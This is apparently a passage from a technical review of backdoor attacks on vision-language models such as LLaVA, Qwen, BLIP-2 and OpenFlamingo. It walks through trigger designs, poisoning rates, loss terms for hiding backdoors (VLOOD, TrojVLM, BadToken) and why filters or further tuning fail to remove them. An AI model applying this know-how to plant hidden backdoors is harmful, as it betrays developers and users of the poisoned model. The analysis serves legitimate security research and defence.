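| VL-Trojan, LLaVA, with | 9.3% / 98.8% | 0.2% / 96.8% | 0.1% / 99.3% | 2.1% / 62.6% | 26.8% / 77.8% |
| Word and plain patch, Qwen, without | 99.8% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 99.9% | 99.2% / 99.6% | 29.8% / 38.8% | 97.9% / 98.5% |
| Word and plain patch, Qwen, with | 9.8% / 93.6% | 52.0% / 67.1% | 8.4% / 76.8% | 3.2% / 16.4% | 8.8% / 84.7% |

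The image half alone never exceeded 5.7% in any of these runs.

The paper concludes that the attack as a whole gets weaker and that text still dominates, since the text half alone generally succeeds more often than the image half alone. The results for the plain patch on LLaVA fit this. The success rates with and without the patch differ by less than five points, so the model has hardly learned to detect the patch. Half of its training examples with the word call for the target, and half call for the normal answer. If the model can't distinguish them, it should give the target a probability of about one half, and small differences could then determine which answer it actually gives. That may be why the rate is 79.1% for one target and 19.7% for another.

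The other rows fit this conclusion much less well. With VL-Trojan's patch on LLaVA, the text half alone made the model drop its refusal 0.1% of the time, the image half alone never did, and the two together did 99.3% of the time. The model needed both halves, which is the purpose of a combined trigger.

Qwen's result is more surprising. At this poisoning rate, the plain patch alone had triggered the fixed refusal only 5.2% of the time, yet with negatives the patch determined whether a prompt containing the word got the refusal. This is probably because the patch's effect was easier to learn with negatives. Without a text trigger, the patch has to raise the target's probability from near zero. Among prompts that contain the word, half already call for the target, so the patch only has to shift a probability that starts near one half. The extra examples may also have helped by adding training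 on the patch.

Such a backdoor is harder to find. A developer who tried thousands of suspicious phrases on ordinary pictures would see almost nothing.

### Why a text trigger alone failed in VL-Trojan

In one experiment the image was the stronger trigger, which conflicts with the findings above. Liang and colleagues altered 58 triplets, a poisoning rate of 0.25%. The text trigger alone then succeeded 0.96% of the time on COCO and 0.10% on Flickr-30K. The optimized patch alone succeeded 96.68% of the time on COCO, and adding the text trigger raised that only to 97.86%.

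The string itself is unlikely to be the cause. *BackdoorVLM* used the same search method to find a three-letter string and trained on the combined trigger. That string alone then produced the fixed refusal on LLaVA 100.0% of the time.

Liang and colleagues attribute this to the poisoning rate. Two OpenFlamingo results at a 0.5% rate support their explanation. In the test with unknown encoders, adding text raised the ViT-H/14 patch's attack success rate from 0.68% to 99.64%, and in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks*, a trigger of six special characters exceeded 99%. The text trigger's success rate may therefore rise sharply somewhere between 58 and 116 altered triplets, as the plain patch's did.

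The poisoning rate can't fully explain the difference between the papers, though. The formula that ordered the patch results gives 11 for the failed run on OpenFlamingo but only 6 for the benchmark's run at 1%, where text triggers were nearly perfect. OpenFlamingo seems to need more training than LLaVA to learn a text trigger.

The most likely reason is that Liang and colleagues kept the language model frozen, while *BackdoorVLM* trained it. A trainable language model can directly learn to associate a strange word with an answer. In OpenFlamingo, the cross-attention layers between the frozen layers have to learn this association. They receive the text, but they were built to bring image information into the answer. A frozen language model may hinder text triggers much as a frozen encoder hinders image triggers. This is an inference, since neither paper tested the same text trigger with the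 language model both frozen and trained.

The design of the connector should matter as well. LLaVA's projection layer and BLIP-2's Q-Former receive only the image. If a developer trains the connector alone, its output is the same whether or not the instruction contains a trigger, so training can hardly plant a text backdoor. One result in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* supports this. When the style of the pictures changed between training and testing, a combined MABA trigger kept its full success rate on OpenFlamingo but only 15% to 17% of it on BLIP-2. If BLIP-2 had learned the text half of the trigger, that half should still have worked on the new pictures. But the two models differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

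On this reading, "text dominates" applies to models whose language model is trainable, which includes most adaptations of LLaVA and Qwen. A model with a frozen language model and few altered examples can instead learn an image trigger optimized against the encoder. An experiment that planted one rare word in LLaVA at several poisoning rates, training only the connector in some runs and the language model in others, would settle the question with little compute.

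### A mismatch between image and text as the trigger

A trigger can also be a mismatch between the picture and the question, as in BadSem, an attack proposed by Zhong and colleagues. If the picture shows a white curtain and the question asks about a red one, the model gives the attacker's chosen word. Neither the word "red" nor the curtain is a trigger alone, so the model answers normally when the question asks about a red bus and the picture shows one.

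The attacker only alters data and needs no knowledge of the model. Zhong and colleagues started from two collections of questions about pictures, VQAv2 and GQA, and created mismatches in two ways:

- Changing the question. They replaced a color or an object in the question with one that the picture doesn't show.
- Changing the picture. They recolored the object that the question mentions, or used an image-editing model to replace it with another.

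Zhong and colleagues then checked each altered pair with three other vision-language models and kept the pair only if at least two of them classified the item as absent from the picture.

They tuned LLaVA-1.5, two sizes of Qwen2-VL and an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 clean examples and 250 mismatched ones. The attack succeeded at least 99.21% of the time when the mismatch came from changing the question, and 90.97% to 98.60% of the time when it came from changing the picture. With only 50 mismatched examples, changing the object in the question still worked 88.89% to 95.97% of the time on the two larger models.

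These figures are generous because each test question comes with several mismatched versions, and the attack counts as a success if any of them produces the target word. If there were four versions and each independently worked 60% of the time, the reported rate would be 97.4%. Zhong and colleagues also plot a stricter rate that counts every attempt, and it rises with the poisoning rate on all four models.

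Some results are also unstable. On the same data and the larger Qwen2-VL, the attack that changes the object in the question succeeded 94.86% of the time with 50 mismatched and 5,000 clean examples, but only 35.93% of the time with 150 mismatched and 3,000 clean examples. Unless one figure is an error, individual runs vary so much that small differences between methods are meaningless.

Tests on matching pairs suggest that the models learned to detect mismatches and did not score well just by, for example, reacting to certain words. With 100 mismatched examples, the object version gave the target word on at most 1.11% of matching pairs. The color version was less precise. On LLaVA, mismatches made by recoloring pictures caused false activations on 6.80% of matching color questions and lowered accuracy on them from 62.20% to 57.80%. In a related experiment, adding matching color examples to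 the training data brought LLaVA's false activations below 0.5%. Those examples serve the same purpose as the negatives in *BackdoorVLM*, since they contain the same words and objects without the contradiction.

Another worry is that a model tuned on edited pictures might learn to spot traces of editing. Zhong and colleagues tested such models on unedited pictures with altered questions. For objects, the attack still succeeded 93.41% to 99.58% of the time, so editing traces can't be the main trigger. The evidence is weaker for colors, where the Llama model's attack success rate on GQA fell from 94.99% to 40.24%.

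When a backdoor was planted with color mismatches and tested on object mismatches, or the reverse, it activated on 0.81% to 20.81% of inputs, depending on the model and dataset. The models seem to have learned something closer to "the color in the question is not in the picture" than to a general rule about contradictions.

An ordinary user can set off this backdoor by mistake. Zhong and colleagues consider this a realistic danger, citing color-blind users and people who confuse similar products. Accidental triggering also makes the backdoor easier to discover, because a model that answers an honest mistake with a strange word will attract attention. However, a filter that looks for odd strings or patches would not detect it. Further tuning on 500 clean examples reduced the success rate by about ten points at most and left it above 80%.

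### Setting off a text backdoor with a picture

Text backdoors are easy to plant and image triggers are easy to hide, so an attacker might want to plant the backdoor with text and activate it with a picture. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this, called backdoor infection, without altering any pictures during training.

The method relies on the fact that models such as LLaVA put the picture's vectors and the word vectors in one sequence. Suppose that training on text has planted a backdoor whose trigger word has the embedding $\tau$. If the attacker can change the picture so that one of its vectors equals $\tau$, the language model receives the trigger even though the instruction is clean. With image encoder $E$, connector $P$, picture $I$ and a small change $\delta$, the condition is

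$$\big(P(E(I+\delta))\big)_j = \tau \quad \text{for some position } j$$

LLaVA-1.5 has 576 positions where this could happen. Wang and colleagues assume that a vector's content matters much more than its position, noting in support that a trigger word usually works anywhere in a prompt. They show that the picture can be exactly as effective as the word if this assumption holds and the encoder and connector can be inverted.

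Real encoders can't be inverted in practice, so the attacker uses gradient steps to adjust $\delta$ until the picture's vectors are more similar to the trigger's embedding, within a limit on how much the pixels may change. This search needs gradients only through the encoder and connector, which together have hundreds of millions of parameters, compared with billions for the whole model. The attacker doesn't change the model, but must know its weights and the original trigger.

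Wang and colleagues planted text backdoors in 13 public models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families, using four kinds of trigger and four target behaviors. They trained the models only on text examples, so the vision encoders stayed unchanged. They kept the combinations in which the text backdoor measurably worked, then searched for pictures that would activate it.

Their headline result is an improvement in attack success rate of up to 330% on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3. This needs care, because their measure of improvement is relative. If $a_0$ is the success rate without a trigger, $a_t$ with the text trigger and $a_v$ with the altered picture, the score for a successful infection is

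$$\frac{a_v - a_0}{a_t - a_0}$$

For instance, rates of 10%, 20% and 43% would give 330%. If the headline figure is on this scale, it could come from a case where the text trigger barely worked. The scoring also leaves out replies that are empty or contain a non-English sentence, which could inflate the measured success of a search that sometimes makes the model write nonsense.

An attacker with the weights could also search directly for a picture that produces the target, without using the trigger's embedding. Wang and colleagues report that their method is more efficient and effective than such searches, and harder to detect. The backdoor helps by giving the search a known embedding to match. A developer who strips suspicious strings from users' instructions would not block attacks that use images.

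Wang and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models that process image and text vectors together through self-attention, because cross-attention keeps the two distinct. It doesn't cover OpenFlamingo, whose language model receives image vectors through cross-attention rather than in its text sequence.

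## Planting a backdoor without the original training data

An attacker who controls training can choose the loss function but may not have the original training data. For example, if a company publishes a captioning model's weights but keeps its tuning set private, an attacker who wants to release a backdoored copy has to use public image-text pairs from another source, perhaps a few thousand of them. The copy must insert the attacker's text when a picture contains the trigger and otherwise behave like the original. For the backdoor to stay hidden, the rest of a triggered answer must still describe the picture.

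A backdoor is harder to hide when the attacker tunes the model on data that differs from the original training data. Any tuning shifts a model's answers towards the style of the new examples, so a user who compares the tuned copy with the original may notice a change.

### TrojVLM and the text around the insertion

*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the first attack to focus on keeping the rest of the answer correct, still assumed that the attacker had all the training data. Lyu, Pang and colleagues first tuned BLIP-2 for captioning or question answering, then trained only the Q-Former on a mixture of clean and triggered examples. The trigger was a patch 20 pixels wide, and the target output was the correct caption with a word, sentence or website address inserted at a random point.

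Their ordinary loss averages over the clean and triggered examples separately. As written, it gives the triggered examples half the total weight at any poisoning rate, including the 10% used for their main results. This helps explain why a plain patch works here even though the encoder is frozen.

With the ordinary loss alone, the model sometimes wrote nonsense such as "eating a spoon", or repeated the attacker's text. Lyu and colleagues think the insertions disrupt the links between words that the language model had learned. Their remedy compares embeddings as well as tokens. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the correct token at position $t$, and $\hat e_t$ the embedding that the model predicts there. The added loss is

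$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_c}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(\hat e_t, e_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_p}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(\hat e_t, e_t)\Big]$$

where $D_c$ holds the clean examples and $D_p$ the triggered ones. The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the exact token. The cosine term also rewards a prediction that lies near the right word, which may matter when there is little data to learn from.

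The added loss improved caption quality modestly. Lyu and colleagues measured caption quality on triggered pictures from Flickr8k, a set of about 8,000 captioned photographs, after deleting the attacker's text. When the target was a sentence, CIDEr was 114.3 with the added loss and 108.4 without it, and the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time in both cases. For the other two kinds of target, the added loss raised CIDEr by 2.3 and 3.6 points.

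Attack success rates on three captioning datasets ranged from 97.6% to 99.7%. Clean captions scored slightly higher than before the attack, probably because the model had received more training on the same kind of data, so an attacker with different data might not see this gain.

### VLOOD's three terms

VLOOD, introduced in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, plants a backdoor without the original training data. The attacker has the finished model and 3,000 image-text pairs from another dataset. The attacker copies each pair, adds a small noise patch to the copied image and inserts a fixed sentence into its caption. The model then trains on the originals and the altered copies, 6,000 examples in total.

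The ordinary loss applies to both halves. VLOOD adds a term for each half and a weight that shifts between them.

**Distillation on clean inputs.** Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Here the original model is the teacher. If $p_0$ is its probability distribution over the next token $v$ and $p$ is the distribution of the model in training, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CKP}} = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(I,x)\in D_c}\;\sum_{v} p_0(v\mid I,x)\,\ln\frac{p_0(v\mid I,x)}{p(v\mid I,x)}$$

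The term is zero when the original and new models' distributions match. Suppose the original model would almost never begin the attacker's sentence at some point in a caption, but the new model begins it with a probability of 40%, with the probabilities of all other tokens scaled down equally. The term is then about $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$. The attacker can compute it without the original training data by using the original model's outputs as the reference.

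**An L1 distance on triggered inputs.** The L1 distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Let $a_i$ be the predicted embedding of token $i$ in a triggered caption of $n$ tokens, and $e_i$ the correct one. VLOOD averages the distances and passes the result through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert a_i - e_i\rVert_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CCP}} = \frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{D_p}\frac{1}{1+e^{-S}}$$

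The paper's rationale is that an L1 distance tolerates outliers and tends to leave most entries identical, so the caption should keep its meaning around the inserted sentence. But the sigmoid is nearly flat when $S$ is large. If an embedding has 2,000 entries that differ by 0.01 on average, $S$ is 20 and the sigmoid's slope is about two billionths. Unless the code rescales the embeddings first, this term can have little effect on training.

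**A moving weight.** The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\big(\mathcal{L}(D_c) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CKP}}\big) + \lambda\big(\mathcal{L}(D_p) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CCP}}\big)$$

and after each pass through the data, the attacker updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{triggered}})$$

Each $A$ measures how well the model predicts the responses in that half. If the model does better on clean pictures, $\lambda$ rises and the next pass puts more weight on triggered ones. This works only if a higher $A$ means better predictions. The paper computes $A$ from cross-entropy, which normally falls as predictions improve, so the sign must change somewhere in the code.

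The main results match those of a run that started at $\lambda = 1$. At that value the clean terms have no weight, so the first pass would have trained only the backdoor, and later passes would have restored the model's behaviour on clean pictures. Starting at 0.2 gave nearly the same final result but took 18 passes instead of 3.

### What goes wrong with plain training

The ablation on Flickr8k used training pairs from COCO. Before the attack, the model's CIDEr score was 113.5. The scores for triggered pictures again exclude the attacker's sentence.

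| Training loss | CIDEr, clean | False activation rate | CIDEr, triggered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 111.9 | 62.7% | 111.4 | 99.9% |
| With distillation | 114.0 | 0.0% | 111.6 | 0.0% |
| With L1 term | 107.6 | 85.2% | 109.5 | 99.9% |
| With moving weight | 104.0 | 0.0% | 109.7 | 99.9% |
| With distillation and L1 term | 114.1 | 0.0% | 111.6 | 0.0% |
| Full VLOOD | 115.0 | 0.0% | 110.7 | 99.9% |

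Plain training easily makes the model produce the sentence, but the model also produces it for most clean pictures, which would expose the backdoor at once.

The simple case from the section on frozen encoders, a model that can't see the trigger at all, helps here. If the triggered examples have total weight $w_p$ and the clean ones $w_c$, the best probability for the target output is

$$p = \frac{w_p}{w_p + w_c}$$

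With half the examples triggered, $p$ is one half, and small differences decide whether the sentence appears.

Distillation shifts that balance toward the clean side. The original model gives the attacker's sentence almost no probability, so on this point distillation acts like a second copy of the clean loss. The clean side then has about twice the weight of the triggered side, $p$ falls to about a third, and a model that always picks the most likely token leaves the sentence out. The real model could detect the patch, since its success rate was far above its false activation rate, but the calculation suggests why one extra loss term could take it from nearly always inserting the sentence to never doing so. The moving weight counteracts this by giving the triggered half more influence when the clean half outweighs it.

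The table suggests that the moving weight confines the backdoor to triggered pictures and that distillation then restores caption quality. A second ablation in the same paper contradicts this. When a second copy of the clean loss replaced distillation, the false activation rate was 98.3%. When ordinary losses replaced both new terms, it was 98.5%. That last run amounts to the ordinary loss counted twice with the moving weight, so it should behave much like the fourth row of the table, where the rate was 0.0%. Either the set-ups differed in a way the paper doesn't describe, or the result can change sharply between runs. Distillation and the moving weight together gave no false activations in either ablation, but it isn't clear that the weight alone is enough.

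The evidence for the L1 term is weaker. Adding it to distillation changed almost nothing, and no run removed only this term from the full method. The closest test replaced it with a second copy of the ordinary loss on triggered examples. Clean CIDEr fell from 115.0 to 103.7, but the replacement also gave the triggered examples more weight.

### How many examples, and what happens with questions

VLOOD needs little data. With 1,000 pairs, its success rate on Flickr8k was 99.9%, and it remained at that level at every size up to 5,000. Clean CIDEr rose from 110.3 at 1,000 pairs to 115.0 at 3,000, then fell to 106.1 at 5,000. The paper suggests that the larger sets cause overfitting to the triggered examples. It gives no false activation rates for these runs, although false activations were the main problem in the ablation. At 3,000 pairs, one training pass took about eight minutes on a single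 professional graphics card, so a three-pass run would take less than half an hour.

VLOOD also worked on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, with a success rate of 99.9% on both, although clean CIDEr fell by 3.6 and 4.8 points.

Question answering is a harder test. The next table compares VQA scores on clean pictures for VLOOD, TrojVLM, and a plain white patch that the VLOOD paper used as a baseline. All three attacked BLIP-2, and TrojVLM had training data from the right source.

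| Attack | OK-VQA score | False activation | Success | VQAv2 score | False activation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | – | – | 66.1 | – | – |
| TrojVLM | 43.4 | 0.0% | 98.1% | 65.5 | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| Plain patch | 37.4 | 5.8% | 99.8% | 57.4 | 14.7% | 99.9% |
| VLOOD | 39.4 | 2.1% | 97.7% | 60.9 | 0.7% | 98.3% |

VLOOD's false activation rates are low, but they matter for a model that many people use. If false activations were independent, a user who asked 100 ordinary questions would have about an 88% chance of seeing the attacker's sentence at least once at the OK-VQA rate, and a 50% chance at the VQAv2 rate.

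The drop in accuracy is larger than false activations can explain. VLOOD lost more than five points on each set, while the attacker's sentence appeared in at most 2.1% of clean answers. TrojVLM lost less than two points. The two attacks used different target sentences and loss functions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the wrong training data probably accounts for much of the gap. A developer who compared the copy with the original on a standard test would notice a drop of that size.

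### How different the data really was

The appendix of *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* lists the training set behind each result:

| Evaluated on | Attacker's training pairs from |
|---|---|
| Flickr8k, Flickr30k | COCO |
| COCO | Flickr8k |
| OK-VQA | VQAv2 |
| VQAv2 | OK-VQA |

The paper calls each pairing out-of-distribution because the datasets differ, but it doesn't measure how much. The captioning datasets are similar. COCO, Flickr8k and Flickr30k all contain photographs of everyday scenes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, each with several short captions that paid workers wrote, and Flickr30k extends Flickr8k. COCO leans towards common objects and the Flickr sets towards people and animals doing things, but a caption such as "a dog running on a beach" would fit any of them.

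VLOOD's ablation suggests that COCO and Flickr8k are not very different. After plain training on COCO pairs, the model's clean CIDEr on Flickr8k was 111.9, only 1.6 points below the unattacked model's. If the datasets were very different, even the clean half of the training should have lowered the score more.

The two question sets differ more from each other. OK-VQA questions need knowledge from outside the picture, while VQAv2 questions are mostly about what is visible, and VLOOD lost accuracy on this pair. The attacker still knew the task and trained on it. A harder test would give the attacker holiday photographs to backdoor a model that describes X-rays, or captioning pairs to backdoor a model that answers questions about charts.

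The other condition that favors VLOOD is that half of its training set has the trigger. Each triggered picture also has a clean copy, which makes the patch easy to isolate. An attacker who can only add data could not arrange this. To reach the same share with the 20,000 clean examples in *BackdoorVLM*, they would have to insert 20,000 triggered ones. VLOOD's 3,000 triggered examples over three passes give the model 9,000 exposures, about 26 times the 348 in VL-Trojan's run with 116 altered triplets. The distillation term and the moving weight also require control of the training, so VLOOD's results are weak evidence of how well poisoning a dataset alone would work.

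Other attacks that involve training work with even less suitable data. BadVision needed only unlabelled photographs, and *Under the Skin* planted its backdoors using only text examples.

### BadToken's smaller changes

An attacker who has the finished model can also use it to write the training captions. *BadToken* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 2,000 COCO pictures. Because the clean captions are the model's own, training on them requires almost no change in its behaviour. This handles the mismatch in style more simply than distillation does.

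Their attack can change an answer in two ways. In token substitution, the trigger makes the model replace one chosen word with another, such as "dog" with "cat", and leave the rest unchanged. If the answer wouldn't contain "dog", the trigger has no effect. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a driving system, where changing "red" to "green" in a description of a traffic light could cause a crash. In token addition, the model gives its normal answer and then adds a phrase, such as a link.

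Substitution needs examples that teach the model when to hold back. Half of its pictures have captions that contain the source word. The other half are random pictures that get the trigger but keep their original captions. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(D_p) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(D_c) - \beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(P(E(I)),\,P_0(E_0(I))\big)\big]$$

where $E$ and $P$ are the encoder and connector in training, and $E_0$ and $P_0$ are frozen copies of the originals. The last term is there because, unlike TrojVLM and VLOOD, BadToken trains every part of the model, through LoRA. The term keeps the vectors for clean pictures close to those the language model is used to.

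The next table gives Yuan and colleagues' results on LLaVA-1.5 for two attacks, replacing "dog" with "cat" and adding a link. Each cell shows the false activation rate, then the attack success rate. Each test used 100 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Setting | Substitution | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, 2,000 pictures | 1% / 98% | 0% / 100% |
| 1,000 pictures | 3% / 97% | 0% / 96% |
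| 500 pictures | 35% / 45% | 65% / 68% |
| No loss on clean examples ($\alpha = 1$) | 90% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Stronger embedding term ($\beta = 4$) | 2% / 83% | 0% / 88% |
| Vision encoder frozen | 1% / 26% | 0% / 48% |

With 500 pictures, the two rates are almost equal, so the model has learned to make the attacker's change whether or not the trigger is present. Removing the clean loss has the same effect, but stronger. Strengthening the embedding term weakens the backdoor, as distillation did in VLOOD. Removing that term ($\beta = 0$) leaves the substitution attack at 97% but badly damages clean captions.

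In the last row, freezing the encoder cuts substitution from 98% to 26% with the same trigger, data and loss weights. This is the most direct evidence in this literature that a frozen encoder slows the learning of an image trigger. A small trigger can still work with a frozen encoder, since TrojVLM and VLOOD exceeded 97% that way. BadToken trained for only three passes over its small set, and a longer run might have closed some of the gap.

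The attack transferred poorly from captions to questions. On LLaVA, the success rate of substitution averaged 97.4% for captions and 65.2% for answers to questions across five word pairs. For addition, the average across five phrases fell from 99.6% to 28.2%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop for addition to the shortness of the answers, which leaves little room for a long phrase. Another possible cause is that the backdoor training used only requests to describe a picture. The success rate stayed at 95% or higher when that request was reworded, but answering a question is a different task.

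Yuan and colleagues also compare BadToken with a plain patch, which reached 42% on substitution. The patch appeared in only a tenth of that baseline's training examples, so the comparison partly measures the effect of the poisoning rate.

As a defence, further tuning on 1,000 clean examples quickly removed the added link, but substitution still worked 90% of the time after five passes, and its false activation rate had risen to 15%. A second defence reconstructs each picture before the model receives it. This cut the success rate of the default trigger, a small logo, from 98% to 22% on substitution, but a patch trigger still worked 100% of the time on addition.

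### BadToken in the benchmark

Of these three attacks, *BackdoorVLM* reran only BadToken. It ran the attack on LLaVA-1.5 with the original loss weights but used its own plain patch, data and 5% poisoning rate. The table's second row shows ordinary LoRA tuning of the whole model, and the third shows LoRA tuning of only the language model and projection layer.

| Training | VQA score after refusal attack | Fixed refusal, false / success | Swapped concept, false / success |
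|---|---|---|---|
| BadToken | 65.6 | 0.1% / 99.9% | 20.3% / 25.7% |
| Everything, LoRA | 72.4 | 0.1% / 100.0% | 12.8% / 21.1% |
| Language model and projection, LoRA | 74.0 | 0.2% / 99.5% | 0.0% / 82.3% |

BadToken was designed for swapping one concept for another, but when the task was to replace "car" with "banana", the model made the swap almost as often without the trigger as with it. BadToken's losses may not be the cause, since ordinary LoRA tuning of the whole model failed in much the same way. The benchmark's training data also had far fewer triggered examples than the data in BadToken's own experiments, where every training picture appeared with the trigger and the model had written all the captions. The high success rate in the original paper seems to depend on that data as much as on the loss.

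The damage to clean answers is a more serious problem. BadToken lowered the VQA score by 11 points from the untuned model's 76.7, while ordinary LoRA tuning of the whole model lowered it by about four. Yuan and colleagues had found little change, but they scored answers by their word overlap with references that GPT-4o wrote. On captions, the clean LLaVA scored only about 6 out of 100 on one of their two measures, so a drop would be hard to detect.

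## When the user's images differ from the attacker's

VLOOD's attacker used pictures from another collection, but they were still everyday photographs like the user's. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* tested a larger difference. The researchers tuned OpenFlamingo on pictures that an image generator had redrawn in another style, then tested two triggers on ordinary photographs. A faint overlay still worked on nearly all of them, but a small patch failed on more than three-quarters, though it had worked almost every time without the change of style.

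The attacker in this study can only alter data and knows nothing about the user's images. The attacker's pictures are unusual, while the user's are ordinary.

### Six altered datasets

The researchers started from the captioning part of MIMIC-IT, a public collection of instruction-tuning examples, and made six new versions of it. Their *Supplementary Material of "Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift"* describes the process:

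- Images. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, redrew each picture in one of two styles. "Expressionism" has vivid colors, simple shapes and visible brushwork, and "Realism" has cold, muted colors and fine detail. A medium strength setting kept part of the original picture.
- Questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened or expanded each question without changing its meaning.
- Answers. The same model cut each answer to at most 20 words, or made it at least 100 words longer.

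In the main image tests, the whole tuning set was in one of the two styles, so clean and triggered examples looked alike apart from the trigger. The test images came from COCO and Flickr-30K.

To measure how far each version had moved from the original, the researchers used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between every picture and its text. They then compared the two distributions of similarities with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

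$$D = \max_s \big|F_0(s) - F_1(s)\big|$$

Here $F_0(s)$ is the share of original pairs with a similarity of at most $s$, and $F_1(s)$ is the same share for the new version. If 20% of the original pairs but 80% of the restyled pairs have a similarity of at most 0.15, then $D$ is at least 0.6. $D$ is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap.

The statistic was about 0.60 for both image styles, 0.38 and 0.39 for the two question sets, and 0.28 and 0.14 for the two answer sets. These numbers reflect how well the pictures match their text, not how the pictures look, so a set of X-rays with accurate reports could in principle have nearly the same distribution as holiday photographs with accurate captions.

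### Ten attacks in three groups

The researchers chose ten older attacks and sorted them by what the trigger depends on:

- Fixed triggers are the same for every input. The group contains the plain patch (BadNets), the Blended overlay, rare character strings scattered through the question (TextBadNets) and an added sentence (AddSent).
- Content-dependent triggers change with the input. These are LowFrequency, the WaNet warp and StyleBkd, which rewrites the question in a Shakespearean style.
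- Model-optimized triggers come from a search or a trained network. These are InputAware, GCG and DualKey, which tunes a patch until CLIP matches it to a description of a banana and also adds special words to the question.

The boundaries between the categories are loose. According to the supplement, LowFrequency changes every image's frequency spectrum by the same amount at the same place, so it could just as well count as fixed.

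### A score for how much of the attack survives

The researchers wanted to separate attacks that were weak from the start from attacks that the shift had weakened. Let $a_k$ be the success rate on the attacker's data and $a_t$ the rate on the user's. The CVPR version of the paper prints the generalization score, called ASR-G, as

$$G = \min\left[1 + \frac{a_k - a_t}{\max(a_k, a_t)},\; 1\right]$$

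This can't be the formula they used. The patch succeeded on about 99.5% of COCO pictures without a shift and on 7.68% after training on Expressionism images. The fraction is then $(99.5 - 7.68)/99.5 \approx 0.92$, the sum is 1.92, and the cap reduces it to 1, a perfect score for an attack that has almost stopped working. The paper's own table gives the patch 0.08. Swapping the two rates in the numerator produces that value, and the formula then simplifies to

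$$G = \min\left(1,\; \frac{a_t}{a_k}\right)$$

All the published image-shift scores fit this ratio, so a score of 0.08 means that the trigger kept 8% of its original success rate.

The baseline $a_k$ seems to come from a separate model, tuned and tested on ordinary pictures. In the table, dividing InputAware's success rate on COCO by its score gives an $a_k$ of about 53.6% for both styles. If $a_k$ came from testing each model on its own restyled pictures, the two values would probably differ. The score therefore seems to compare two models rather than one model on two kinds of picture.

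The ratio can also hide both weak attacks and improvements. StyleBkd scored 0.93 in one test with a success rate of only 23.52%, because it had been almost as weak before the shift. DualKey's success rate rose from about 77% to 97.36% on COCO, but its score was capped at 1.00.

### What happened to the image triggers

The next table gives attack success rates at a 5% poisoning rate after tuning only on restyled pictures. The last column gives the mean score over the two test sets, first for Expressionism and then for Realism.

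| Trigger | Expressionism, COCO | Expressionism, Flickr-30K | Realism, COCO | Realism, Flickr-30K | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7.68% | 12.60% | 14.32% | 22.50% | 0.11 / 0.18 |
| Blended | 99.20% | 98.70% | 98.42% | 96.90% | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| LowFrequency | 51.48% | 59.20% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.73 / 0.01 |
| WaNet | 0.84% | 0.20% | 0.86% | 0.50% | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| InputAware | 32.70% | 7.90% | 7.50% | 8.90% | 0.39 / 0.16 |
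| DualKey | 97.36% | 96.90% | 39.94% | 48.60% | 1.00 / 0.54 |

Caption quality on clean images fell much less. CIDEr scores on COCO were between 81.8 and 84.0, compared with about 87 after tuning on the original pictures and 74 before any tuning. A developer who checked caption quality would see a small drop whether or not the backdoor still worked.

The researchers conclude that Realism weakens the attacks more than Expressionism because it is further from the original pictures. LowFrequency and DualKey fit this explanation, but the patch did better under Realism on both test sets. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics for the two styles, 0.604 and 0.597, are too close to explain why LowFrequency kept 73% of its success under Expressionism but 1% under Realism. Realism's cold, muted colors may interfere with a trigger that changes brightness and color.

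### Why a few ordinary pictures rescue the patch

The patch and Blended gave opposite results even though both are fixed triggers. To find out why, the researchers mixed the restyled set with the original one in different proportions and tuned a new model on each mixture. The table shows success rates on COCO, with the share of restyled images at the top.

| Trigger and style | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
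|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, Expressionism | 99.52% | 99.22% | 98.58% | 92.63% | 87.56% | 7.68% |
| Patch, Realism | 99.50% | 93.76% | 91.30% | 85.96% | 44.50% | 14.32% |
| WaNet, Expressionism | 83.18% | 45.22% | 11.40% | 3.38% | 0.98% | 0.84% |
| WaNet, Realism | 88.28% | 67.12% | 6.28% | 1.66% | 1.04% | 0.86% |
| DualKey, Expressionism | 1.20% | 30.14% | 55.76% | 63.96% | 99.34% | 97.36% |
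| DualKey, Realism | 29.14% | 16.92% | 91.20% | 60.02% | 1.24% | 39.94% |

Blended stayed at or above 97.85% on COCO in every mixture. The patch regained most of its effectiveness under Expressionism when only 2% of the tuning pictures were ordinary photographs. The researchers explain that the model had failed to separate the patch from the style of the pictures around it.

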